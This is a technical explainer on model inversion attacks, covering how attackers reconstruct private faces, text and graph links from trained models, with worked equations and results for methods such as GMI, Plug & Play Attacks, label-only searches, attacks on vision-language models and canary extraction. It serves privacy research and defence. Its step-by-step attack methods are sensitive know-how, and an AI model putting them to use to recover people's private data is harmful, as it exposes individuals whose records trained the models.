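# Model inversion attacks on images, text and graphs: why they differ and what that means for attackers

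## What a model inversion attack is given and what it recovers

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct private data, either the model's training examples or inputs it processed later. A machine-learning model is a function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts until its outputs fit a set of training examples. Developers often release the model but keep the examples private. For example, a medical consortium may publish a formula that predicts a patient's drug dose but withhold the patients' records. The formula still depends on those records, and a model inversion attack uses that dependence to work back from the formula to the records. Researchers have carried out such attacks on models of photographs, text and graphs, which are networks of linked items such as people and their friendships.

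### The general objective

Call the model under attack the target model, and write it as a function f that turns an input x into an output y. The attacker has some form of access to f, an output y, and outside knowledge of what plausible inputs look like, which researchers call a prior. The task is to find an input x that is probable given y. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

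p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The factor p(y | x) measures how well a candidate x accounts for the output, and p(x) measures how plausible the candidate was before anyone looked at the output. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the most probable x becomes the one with the smallest total:

x̂ = argmin over x of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · R(x) ]

Here L is the mismatch between the candidate's output and y, R is the candidate's implausibility, and λ sets their relative weight. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), gives the objective in this form for images. Its versions for text and graphs keep the mismatch term but change the space of candidates.

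The implausibility term is needed because a model's output is usually much smaller than its input, so many inputs can produce the same output and mismatch alone cannot distinguish them. For example, a face classifier that takes 10,304 pixel values and returns scores for 40 people gives the same scores to an enormous number of images, most of which do not look like faces.

The attacker can get the output y in two ways. Sometimes the attacker holds the model's real output for one secret input, such as the vector that a search service stored for a private email, and this output can be used to recover that input. In other attacks there is no such output, so the attacker makes one up for a class, such as "person 17, with full confidence", and can only recover something that the model treats as typical of that class.

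### The first attacks

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. The model was a linear regression, which predicted a patient's stable dose from a weighted sum of their attributes. The attacker had the model, a patient's actual dose and background details, and published figures on how common each attribute value was. From these, the attacker tried to infer which of three variant combinations of the gene VKORC1 the patient had.

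The attacker lists every possible patient record that agrees with the known details and runs each one through the model. The attacker then weights each record by multiplying how common its values are by how likely the patient's real dose is given the model's prediction for that record. Finally, the attacker adds up the weights for each gene variant and guesses the variant with the largest sum.

The attack guessed a patient's VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. This was within about five percentage points of a regression that the researchers trained on the private data to predict the genotype. However, accuracy was only about 4% higher for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. Most of the gain therefore came from a real medical relation between gene and dose, and the published model would have exposed a patient who never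 contributed a record almost as much as one who did.

An attacker can try every candidate when the unknown attribute has three possible values, but there are far too many possible photographs to try. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used gradient descent instead. Starting from an image of zeros, the attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the target person's score, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats for up to 5,000 steps.

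They trained three small neural networks on photographs of 40 people and asked paid online workers to match each reconstruction to one of five faces, or to say the person was not among them. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall and identified the person up to 87% of the time when the right face was shown. Reconstructions from the two more complex networks were fainter and blurrier. The attack used hardly any prior. The researchers set the extra term in their objective to zero, and they cleaned up the image between steps, by removing noise and sharpening, for only one network. This was enough for networks with at most two hidden layers, but on deep networks the same pixel search tends to produce images that score highly and show nothing recognisable.

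### Searching for each target, or training a decoder once

Both of these attacks start a new search for every target. An attacker can instead train a decoder, a second model g that maps outputs back to inputs. The attacker collects public inputs x₁, x₂, … of the same kind as the private ones, runs them through the target model to get y₁, y₂, …, and trains g to minimize the total error Σ ‖g(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖². For text, the usual loss is the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true words. Once trained, the decoder reconstructs any new target in a single pass.

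The decoder's objective has no term that penalizes implausible reconstructions, but the decoder still learns a prior from its training set. If it has trained only on faces, it returns something like a face for any output it receives. Its guesses therefore get worse if the public data differ from the private data, or if the attacker collected the training pairs through a different interface from the one the victim uses.

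An attacker has to repeat a search for each target, but a decoder needs data, queries and training only once. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither method always takes more resources, since that depends on how many reconstructions the attacker wants. Some attacks on text combine the two by using a trained corrector to improve a guess over many rounds.

### What the attacker can observe

How well an attacker can reduce the mismatch depends on the exposed signal, meaning what the attacker can see of the target model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and how much these reveal varies widely.

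Gradients are the most informative guide for a search because one computation shows how to change every part of the candidate at once. Without them, an attacker who sees confidence scores can still estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score. In the 2015 face study, this took about two queries per pixel, or more than 20,000 queries per step. At roughly 70 milliseconds per query, each step took about 24 minutes. The two harder networks required thousands of steps, which Fredrikson and colleagues estimated would take 50 to 80 days. With white-box access, the same reconstructions took about 11 and 21 minutes. Later black-box attacks use queries far more efficiently.

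If a model returns only the name of the predicted class, an attacker can't tell whether edits to a candidate input are bringing it closer to the target class until the label changes. Attackers with only labels query many points around a candidate to locate the boundary between classes, or train a substitute model on the labels and use its gradients.

Another signal is the embedding, a vector that a model uses to represent one particular input so that software can compare inputs by comparing vectors. An embedding can hold much more about its input than a class label does. Language models also expose the text they generate, the probabilities they assign to the next word, and, in some shared-computing arrangements, their hidden states, which are the vectors they compute at their inner layers.

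The same 2015 paper includes a small test of how much the signal matters when the kind of data stays the same. BigML, a company that hosts models for others to query, offered decision trees (chains of simple questions that end in a prediction) built from lifestyle surveys. Fredrikson and colleagues first used the 2014 algorithm to infer sensitive survey answers from these trees, but it would have wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornographic videos in the past year. BigML's downloadable trees also listed how many training examples had followed each path. An attack that used these counts produced no false positives on two models for people known to be in the training data, though it was much less precise for everyone else.

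### Pictures, sentences and links as mathematical objects

A digital image is an array of pixel values, each a number on a continuous scale, say from 0 to 1. An image classifier passes the array through layers of arithmetic and returns one score per class. Any small change to the array gives another valid image and a slightly different score, which makes gradient descent possible. A reconstruction still shows the person even if every pixel is slightly off.

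Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ sequences of length twenty. The space of images is also too large to list, but text is also discrete, so a token such as "Monday" can't be changed by a small amount. A language model looks up an embedding vector for each token, computes hidden states layer by layer, and turns them into next-token probabilities, class scores or one embedding for the whole text. An attacker can follow a gradient in the embedding space and end at a point that corresponds to no token. Small errors also matter, because a sentence that is correct except for one surname identifies the wrong person.

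A graph is a set of N nodes and the links between them. Its adjacency matrix A is an N-by-N table in which the entry for nodes u and v is 1 if a link joins them and 0 if not. Nodes usually have features as well, such as a user's profile or the words in a scientific paper. If links have no direction, 2,500 nodes make about 3.1 million pairs, each of which may or may not be linked. A graph neural network computes each node's output from its own features and those of its neighbours, so the output for one node contains information about its links. Links and tokens are both discrete, so many attacks on text and graphs begin with a relaxation, in which the attacker lets the choices take continuous values so that gradients exist, and then converts the result back into real tokens or links. A good prior is also harder to find for graphs. Public photographs of strangers are enough to learn what a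 face looks like, but molecules, friendship networks and citation networks have different patterns from one another.

### What comes back

An attack on an image classifier usually yields a class representative, a picture of what the model takes a class to look like. If the class is one person, the picture can be a recognisable portrait without matching any photograph in the training set. Sources disagree about whether inversion can recover the training images themselves. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, states that inversion lets an adversary fully reconstruct training samples. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states that inversion produces images similar in meaning to the training images and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. For image classifiers, the evidence favours NIST. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative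 Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li and colleagues, 2025) checked individual training images and found that many withstood even the most advanced attack. Exact recovery is possible under other conditions. NIST cites one method that works when the attacker already has every other training record, and another that extracts training examples from the parameters of certain small networks.

Attacks on text embeddings try to recover one particular text, ideally word for word. The person at risk is whoever submitted the text, which may never have been in anyone's training set. Zhou and colleagues define model inversion as recovering training data or private characteristics that the model represents, and they count embedding inversion as a classical case. This stretches their definition but is sensible, because the attacker still has to find an x that fits a given y.

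Model inversion attacks on graphs usually aim to recover the links between nodes in the training graph. The attacker often already knows the nodes, and sometimes their features. Each inferred link is either right or wrong, so it can't be approximately correct the way a reconstructed image can.

### Neighbouring attacks

Three other attacks are easy to confuse with model inversion. In membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) studied under black-box access, the attacker already has a complete record and only wants to know whether it was in the training set. In model stealing, the attacker copies the target model's behaviour without recovering any data. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs training inputs from the gradients that several parties exchange while training a model together, not from the finished model.

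Papers use "MIA" for both membership inference attacks and model inversion attacks, so readers have to check which attack a paper covers. Model stealing can help a black-box attacker carry out inversion, because the attacker can compute gradients on a good copy of the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists this among the ways one attack enables another.

### The claim that data type decides the attack

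In the first version of their survey, from November 2024, Zhou and colleagues argued that the difficulty of inversion is closely tied to the private data's structure, its semantics and how models process it, and that this had led to approaches "designed with fundamentally different intuitions". In the 2026 revision, they dropped the remark about intuitions and wrote that difficulty depends on structure, semantics and "the interface a deployment exposes". Their new conclusion also ties reconstruction quality, for images, text and graphs alike, to the strength of the prior and the richness of the exposed signal.

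In published work, the type of data and the type of signal the attacker receives tend to vary together. Fang and colleagues point out that attacks on images and graphs mostly target classifiers, while attacks on text mostly target models that generate language or produce embeddings. Comparing a typical image attack with a typical text attack therefore changes both the data and the signal, and the comparison alone cannot show which one made the difference. Less typical cases are more useful for separating the two. Text classifiers expose class scores, as image classifiers do, and some face-recognition systems release embeddings, as text search systems do. If only the structure of the data mattered, an attacker should recover much the same thing from a text classifier as from a text embedding.

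## Images: searching among realistic pictures

Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker with white-box access can almost always adjust the image again. After each small change towards a higher score for, say, person 17, the array is still a valid picture, and the attacker can compute a new gradient from it.

### Why pixel search fails on deep networks

Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces by pixel search only from networks with at most two hidden layers. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran the same search against three deep face-recognition networks, each trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset, cropped and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the targeted person. It was 0% on all three networks, and the targeted person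 was among the classifier's five best guesses at most 1% of the time. The networks under attack, however, assigned every reconstruction to the targeted person.

The search found arrays that score highly but look like noise. A 64 by 64 colour picture consists of 12,288 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An array of 12,288 random numbers looks like television static, and only a tiny fraction of all possible arrays look like faces. Training adjusts a face classifier's scores on photographs of faces, which doesn't force it to give static low scores.

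The number of pixels makes this worse, because many tiny changes add up. A logit is a classifier's raw score for a class, before it is converted into a probability. Suppose the gradient of person 17's logit has an average size of 0.01 across the 12,288 values. If the attacker changes every value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, each in the direction that helps, the logit rises by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 2.5. That multiplies the odds the classifier gives to person 17 by about 12, yet a viewer would hardly notice the change to the image. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, work in the same way. A pixel search runs into them because they are much closer to almost any starting point than a portrait is.

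### Searching a generator's latent code

Zhang and colleagues kept the gradient but changed what it acts on. Their method, generative model inversion or GMI, has two stages. In the first, the attacker collects public pictures of the same kind as the private ones, such as faces from the web, and trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into a picture. The discriminator D scores how real a picture looks. The two train against each other:

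min over G, max over D of [ E D(x) − E D(G(z)) ]

Here x is a real public picture and E stands for an average. Training pushes D to score real pictures above generated ones, and G to close that gap. Zhang and colleagues added a term that rewards the generator when different latent codes give pictures that produce different activations in the target model's inner layers. Without that term, many codes might give pictures that the target model doesn't distinguish, and its gradient wouldn't help the attacker choose between them.

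In the second stage, the attacker leaves the generator as it is and looks for the best latent code:

ẑ = argmin over z of [ −D(G(z)) − λ · log C(G(z)) ]

C(G(z)) is the probability that the target model assigns to the targeted person when it sees the generated picture. The second term is therefore the mismatch from the general objective, and the first is the penalty on implausible pictures. At each step, the gradient runs back through the target model and then the generator to z. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100, took 1,500 steps from each of five random codes, and kept the result that the target model matched best to the targeted person.

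Searching over latent codes helps mainly because nearly every code gives something like a face. It also leaves fewer values to set. A typical latent code has 512 numbers, 24 times fewer than the 12,288 in the small picture, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million. This reduction matters less, because if the attacker searched only along 512 random directions in pixel space, nearly every array would still be static.

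GMI reached an attack accuracy of 28%, 44% and 46% on the three networks where pixel search had scored zero. Zhang and colleagues also tested a generator that produced faces from public data alone, without using the target model. Its portraits were realistic, but its attack accuracy was 0%. GMI had therefore taken the general look of a face from the public pictures and the identity from the target model.

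The method also worked on other kinds of picture. On a classifier of chest X-rays, attack accuracy rose from 14% with pixel search to 71% with GMI. On handwritten digits it rose from 40% to 80%, although the target model had learned only the digits 5 to 9 and the public pictures showed only 0 to 4. Cutting the amount of public data tenfold lowered accuracy by less than seven percentage points, but the style of the data mattered much more. When Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on a different face collection, in which more people wore sunglasses, accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Rotating the faces upright and cropping away the background recovered between half and two thirds of the loss.

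Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for an ideal attacker, a model that predicts better leaks more. They split an input into a sensitive part s and a remainder r, and defined the sensitive part's predictive power under a model f as the average gain in the log-probability of the correct label y when f also sees s:

U = E[ log p_f(y | s, r) − log p_f(y | r) ]

By Bayes' rule, the attacker's best guess about s is proportional to p_f(y | s, r) · p(s | r). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, measures how far this guess is from the truth. Subtracting one model's divergence from another's leaves only the difference between their values of U, so the model with more predictive power always gives the attacker the closer guess. In the experiments, the more sophisticated networks did leak more. The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good prior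 and uses the model perfectly, and real searches fall short of both.

### Four obstacles and what Plug & Play Attacks does about them

GMI needed public pictures that looked much like the private ones. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) tested it with public pictures that were less similar. The target classifier was trained on FaceScrub, a set of tightly cropped photographs of actors, and the public data was FFHQ, a set of Flickr portraits that show the whole head and the background. GMI's attack accuracy was 13.11%, while the paper's own method, PPA, reached 88.46%. The paper attributes the failure of earlier attacks to four obstacles.

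Neither the generator nor the target model is perfect. A weak generator cannot draw some faces at all. PPA uses StyleGAN2, a strong, public, pre-trained generator that the attacker can reuse against any face classifier. The attacker has no similar remedy for flaws in the target model, because no search can recover a feature that the classifier never learned. A classifier only has to learn enough to tell its classes apart, so if one person in the data has a distinctive beard, it may learn the beard and little about the chin or the eyes.

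The public and private pictures also differ in style, which can make the target model's scores for generated pictures unreliable. PPA crops and resizes each generated picture to resemble the private ones before passing it to the target model. It also drops the discriminator from the objective, because the discriminator was trained on public pictures and pulls the search towards them and away from the private ones.

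Another obstacle is that the search can stop at a poor solution, and the usual loss makes this likely. Cross-entropy is L = −log p, where p is the probability the target model gives the target class. Write o for that class's logit. The derivative is

∂L/∂o = p − 1

When the target class has probability p = 0.5, the gradient on its logit is −0.5. At p = 0.99 it is −0.01, fifty times weaker. The gradients on the other logits are the probabilities of the other classes, so their total is 1 − p and shrinks equally fast. The gradient on the latent code is computed from these values, so a search that starts from the wrong face nearly stops once p is high, with most of that face still in place.

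PPA replaces cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the vector of logits divided by S, the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 for the target class and 0 for every other class. Distances in this geometry grow very fast near the edge of the unit ball, where v lies. Let a be the target logit's share of S. If the other logits are many and small, the gradient on the target logit is roughly −2 / ((1 + a) · S). For a fixed S, this gradient only halves as a goes from 0 to 1, whereas the cross-entropy gradient falls to zero.

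Other, simpler losses also keep the gradient from shrinking as the target's score rises. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) uses the highest logit among the other classes minus the target logit. The gradient is −1 on the target logit and +1 on the rival logit, however high the target's score already is. In a test on 100 people, this loss kept raising the target logit throughout the search, while the logit levelled off under both cross-entropy and the Poincaré distance.

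The last obstacle is that neural networks are overconfident, so even with a generator, a search can end at a picture that scores close to 1.0 but shows someone else. To counter this, PPA first draws 2,000 random latent codes and keeps the 200 whose pictures the target model scores highest for the target person. During the search it crops each picture slightly differently at every step, so that a picture has to score well in many versions. Afterwards it applies 100 random crops to each finished picture, averages the scores, and keeps the 50 pictures with the highest averages. Struppek and colleagues show three misleading reconstructions that scored close to 1.0 before cropping and close to 0.0 on average after random cropping.

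They also changed one part of the attack at a time, against a deep classifier trained on FaceScrub, to see how much each part contributes:

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 93.95% |
| No random cropping during the search | 92.48% |
| No selection of starting codes | 90.25% |
| No centre crop to match the private pictures | 84.48% |
| No selection of final results | 80.46% |
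| Discriminator term added back | 79.43% |
| Cross-entropy instead of the Poincaré distance | 76.02% |
| BigGAN, a weaker generator, instead of StyleGAN2 | 57.66% |

The choice of generator matters most, although Struppek and colleagues say they spent little time tuning BigGAN. The generator's training data also matters. With a StyleGAN2 trained on faces from works of art, attack accuracy on the same classifier was 75.04%. On a CelebA classifier, using this generator lowered accuracy from 82.96% to 37.14%.

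Later attacks also adjust the generator. Fang and colleagues list IF-GMI, which also optimizes values at the generator's inner layers, and PPDG-MI, which fine-tunes the generator on reconstructions from a first attack as if they were private pictures. Both let the search reach faces that the original generator would rarely produce, but with a weaker guarantee that the result is realistic.

### What the generator does to the gradient

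Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, worked out geometrically why the generator helps so much. The pictures that a generator can produce form a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pixel arrays. At any picture on that surface, only some small changes keep the picture on it, namely those that come from changing the latent code. Let J be the table whose column i records how every pixel responds to a small increase in the i-th latent value. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the latent code is Jᵀg, and a step of size η changes the picture by approximately

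−η · J Jᵀ g

Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes any part of g that is at right angles to every column of J, so parts of the gradient that would only add static have no effect on the picture. The generator therefore filters every step of the search, as well as supplying a realistic starting point.

The filter removes most of the gradient. Peng and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto the surface of realistic pictures, which is 1 if the whole gradient lies along that surface. A random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of latent values and d the number of pixel values, and ordinary face classifiers scored barely more. Two of them scored about 0.15 and 0.18 when the researchers estimated the surface with a component of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Squaring those scores shows that only 2 or 3% of the gradient's squared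 length lies along realistic pictures. An attacker who searches pixels directly also follows the rest of the gradient, and so ends up at noise.

If this account is right, models whose gradients lie closer to the surface should be easier to invert. To test this, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a face classifier with an extra training term that rewards such gradients. As the alignment score rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.92% to 80.76%, even though the classifier's test accuracy fell from 96.53% to 93.75%. When alignment reached 0.406, test accuracy fell to 91.80% and attack accuracy to 69.72%. Alignment improved the attack by only about three points at most, but the result shows that the less accurate of two models can leak more to an actual attack, which does not follow from the 2019 theorem about ideal attackers.

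At each step of a technique called AlignMI, the attacker makes 50 slightly altered copies of the current picture and averages their gradients, instead of computing a single gradient. The part of the gradient that reflects the person's face is similar in every copy, so averaging preserves it. The noise differs from copy to copy, and if it were fully independent, averaging would shrink it by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50. Peng and colleagues tried two ways of altering the copies. Adding random noise to the pixels raised PPA's attack accuracy by 1.55 to 4.85 points across six combinations of classifier and dataset. Random crops, flips and small rotations raised it by 5.24 to 12.71 points. They explain that classifiers do not usually train on noisy pictures, so the added noise lowers their confidence. Either version makes the attack take 1.5 to 3.1 times as long.

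### Attack accuracy on undefended models

Research groups that run PPA on the same kind of target get different scores. For a ResNet-152, a common deep network, trained on FaceScrub with no defence, Struppek and colleagues reported 92.73%. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.93%, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports 82.3%. The gap is much wider on CelebA, where Struppek and colleagues reported 80.61% and Smith and colleagues 45.9%. Each group trained its own target models, and the scores also depend on the classifier used for evaluation, so a difference of a few points between papers means little.

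Smith and colleagues then changed only the loss and the step size. They went back to cross-entropy, which PPA had abandoned, and made the steps ten times larger. They also tried a variant called negative label smoothing, which sets the goal for the target class slightly above 1 and the goals for all other classes slightly below 0. With many classes, the gradient on the target logit is then about p − 1.05, where p is the probability the network assigns to the target class. At p = 0.99 this is −0.06 instead of −0.01, and it never reaches zero. The better of the two versions raised attack accuracy on the undefended network from 82.3% to 96.9% on FaceScrub, and from 45.9% to 69.5% on CelebA. The reconstructions were also closer to the private photographs, as measured by the distance between the vectors that a separate face-recognition network computes for them. The networks therefore already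 contained this information, and some of the earlier shortfall was due to how researchers had tuned the attack.

*Confidently Wrong* helps explain why the search works so well on images. It mapped the target person's score over a slice of the generator's latent space and found that, on an undefended classifier, only a small region around that person scored highly. As the score rose during an attack, the reconstruction moved steadily closer to the person's real photographs. On such a model, the score is therefore a good substitute for that distance, which the attacker cannot see, although some defences break the link between the two.

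### Searching with scores or labels only

All the attacks described so far need gradients from the target model. An attacker without them can estimate them by querying the model, and a generator greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Estimating a gradient by nudging one value at a time takes about two queries per value. That is 24,576 queries per step for a 64 by 64 colour picture, but only 1,024 for a latent code of 512 numbers.

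If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can do without gradients. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The black-box version of MIRROR runs a genetic search over StyleGAN's latent codes. In each generation, it keeps the faces that the target model scores highest for the target person, then combines and alters their codes to make the next generation. RL-MIA trains a reinforcement-learning agent to move through the latent space, with the confidence score as its reward. Liu and Zhu tested RL-MIA on a palmprint classifier with 99.01% accuracy. In 54% of the attacks, both the target model and an independent classifier recognised the reconstruction as the intended person.

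When the model returns only a label, the attacker has even less information. BREP-MI works by finding the boundaries where the label changes. The attacker starts with a code that already gets the target label, samples points at a fixed distance around it, and has the model label each one. The attacker then moves the code away from the points that got other labels. When all the points get the target label, the attacker increases the distance and repeats. The code gradually moves towards the middle of the target class's region, where the most typical faces should be.

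Another label-only method, LOKT, from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), trains substitute models on the target model's labels, then runs a white-box attack on them. The result is limited by how closely the substitutes match the target model. If they distinguish two people by features the target model doesn't use, the search will recover the wrong features.

Diffusion models allow a label-only attack without any search. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, and researchers can train it to follow a label. In Fang and colleagues' DiffusionMI attack, the attacker has the target model label a large set of public pictures. Many strangers will get the label "person 17" because they resemble that person in features the target model relies on. The attacker trains a diffusion model on these pictures and labels,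 uses it to generate pictures of person 17, and keeps the best ones. Fang and colleagues report that these pictures are closer to the private ones than those from earlier GAN-based attacks, by measures designed to match human perception. However, the attacker has to train a new generator for every target model, whereas a PPA attacker can reuse one generator for any face classifier.

Attacks with weaker access to the model also tend to work at lower resolution. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, BREP-MI, RL-MIA and DiffusionMI work at 64 by 64 pixels and LOKT at 128 by 128, while the white-box attack PPA works at 224 by 224. MIRROR's black-box version matches PPA's resolution, but it needs confidence scores. As a general rule, according to Zhou and colleagues, attackers with weaker access need extra queries, priors or substitute models.

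Pictures are continuous, but they give an attacker a gradient to follow only if the target model responds smoothly to them. Even an attacker who has the complete model may therefore have no gradient. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers as small integers so that it runs on cheap devices. Rounding to an integer is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. When Liu and Zhu ran a white-box attack on two quantized palmprint classifiers, the gradient was exactly zero for one, and the software could not compute a gradient for the other. Label-only attacks still work on such models. One of them, BREP-MI, succeeded 63% of the time against an iris classifier that Liu and Zhu had compressed to 4.5 bits per number.

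### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer as a sequence of tokens. Image attacks still have the smooth signal they need, because the model computes a probability for each token of the answer, and that probability changes smoothly with the pixels. The attacker already knows the answer, such as a person's name, and can therefore search a generator's latent codes for the face that makes the name most likely.

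Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) built such an attack, SMI-AW, in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* They fine-tuned open vision-language models on photographs paired with the question "Who is the person in the image?" and the person's name. During training, many models of this type freeze the part that processes pictures. What they learn about a new face is therefore stored in the language model and in the layers that connect the two, and the attacker has to recover the face from there.

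The name usually spans several tokens, and this raises a problem that image classifiers do not have. A search that uses one token at a time gets conflicting directions, because some tokens depend little on the picture. Once the model has written most of a surname, for instance, the last piece may follow from the spelling alone. SMI-AW therefore combines all m tokens into one loss and weights each by how strongly the model attends to the picture when it produces that token:

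L = Σ βᵢ · Lᵢ, with βᵢ = αᵢ / (α₁ + … + αₘ)

Lᵢ is the loss for token i, and αᵢ is the token's total attention to the picture. The attacker recomputes the weights at every step because they change as the reconstructed face changes.

In tests on LLaVA, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, using FaceScrub faces, an image classifier recognised the right person in 37.62% of the reconstructions. The rate was 21.77% when the picture was updated one token at a time and 33.47% with an unweighted average over the tokens. Most of the gain came from treating the name as a whole, and the attention weights added about four points. A multimodal model compared each reconstruction with the private photographs and accepted 61.01% as matches. Human judges making the same comparison accepted between 53% and 61% across four models and three datasets. All of these figures are for class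 representatives, not particular training photographs.

An attacker using SMI-AW needs the model's parameters to compute gradients and its attention values to weight the tokens. The results therefore do not extend to hosted services that return only text, but they do apply to models whose developers publish the parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the released version of LLaVA, without fine-tuning it further, and looked for celebrities whose pictures were in its training data. They show four reconstructions that visibly resemble training photographs of the same people, but four examples are too few to say how often the attack would succeed on a released model.

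## Text from a classifier: searching among separate words

A classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into one to five stars gives a white-box attacker scores and gradients, as a face classifier does. The image method still fails at the first layer, where the model looks up each token's embedding in a table. The gradient shows how to change that embedding to raise the five-star score, but the changed embedding is almost never in the table. Unlike pixel values, token numbers have no meaningful order, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 could be "harbour" and "seven".

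An attacker cannot try every sentence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000¹⁰ possible ten-token sequences, or about 5.9 × 10⁴⁴, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 2 × 10²⁸ years. *Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) attributes part of the difficulty to the number of options, since a pixel value has 256 and a token more than 30,000. But a small colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible versions, a number with almost 30,000 digits, and attackers search pictures successfully because neighbouring pictures get similar scores.

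### Mixing words so that a gradient exists

The simplest approach is for the attacker to start each unknown position with a random vector, let gradient descent move it freely, and replace it with the nearest word in the table only at the end. Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022), in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, tried this and did about as well as random guessing. They then used a relaxation that ties every step of the search to real words.

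For each unknown position i, the attacker sets up a vector zᵢ with one number for every candidate word. A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ,ᵥ = exp(zᵢ,ᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵢ,ᵤ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the largest number dominates. The attacker then mixes the word embeddings w in proportion to the weights and feeds the mixture to the model in place of a word:

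eᵢ = Σᵥ aᵢ,ᵥ · wᵥ

The mixture changes smoothly with zᵢ, so the attacker can backpropagate the loss through the model and the mixture to zᵢ, then update zᵢ by gradient descent, as with an image. At the end, the attacker picks the word with the largest weight at each position.

An invented vocabulary of three words shows what can go wrong in that last step. Let the embeddings be red = (2, 0), green = (0, 2) and blue = (0, 0), and suppose the search arrives at weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The mixture is (0.8, 0.7), which matches none of the three words. Suppose also that the model's loss at any point is the squared distance from (0.8, 0.7), so the search stops at the mixture with a loss of 0. Rounding to red, the word with the largest weight, raises the loss to 1.2² + 0.7² = 1.93. Green's loss is 2.33. Blue has the smallest weight but the lowest loss of the three words, 1.13.

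In this example, the attacker could have corrected the result by taking the nearest word, but only because the invented loss is itself a distance. A real classifier's loss can rise and fall many times between one embedding and the next, which is probably why the nearest-word method failed for Parikh and colleagues.

Lowering the temperature helps because it penalizes mixtures during the search. If the weights above came from T = 1, the same z at T = 0.1 gives 0.786, 0.207 and 0.007. The mixture moves to about (1.57, 0.41), where the loss is 0.68, so the search still has loss to reduce. If the attacker lowers the temperature too early, though, the search gets stuck on whichever word was ahead, because small changes in z barely alter the mixture once one weight is close to 1. Parikh and colleagues started at T = 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.997 after each of 250 steps, ending near 0.047.

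### Completing a planted secret

The researchers tested the relaxation on the kind of model used in voice assistants, which assigns an intent to each request, such as making a call, and a tag to every word. Before training, they planted a canary in the training data, an artificial secret whose recovery shows that the model has memorized it. One canary was "my pin code is" followed by random digits, and others were "call" followed by a number and "color" followed by a string of colour names. The attacker had the model's parameters, the opening words and the correct labels, and searched for the rest of the canary.

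The researchers planted each canary between 1 and 2,000 times and ran ten trials per setting. This table gives the share of trials that recovered the entire secret, at whichever number of repetitions worked best:

| Secret | 4 unknown words | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN digits | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Phone digits | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

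A random guess at a four-digit PIN is right once in 10,000 tries, so 0.50 is far above chance, but the attack needed 1,000 copies of the canary to reach it. With a single copy, it recovered the PIN in 0.10 of trials, and ten trials are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Success also varied between datasets in ways the researchers could not explain. The attack worked best on the Snips dataset, although a smaller one should have been easier to memorize.

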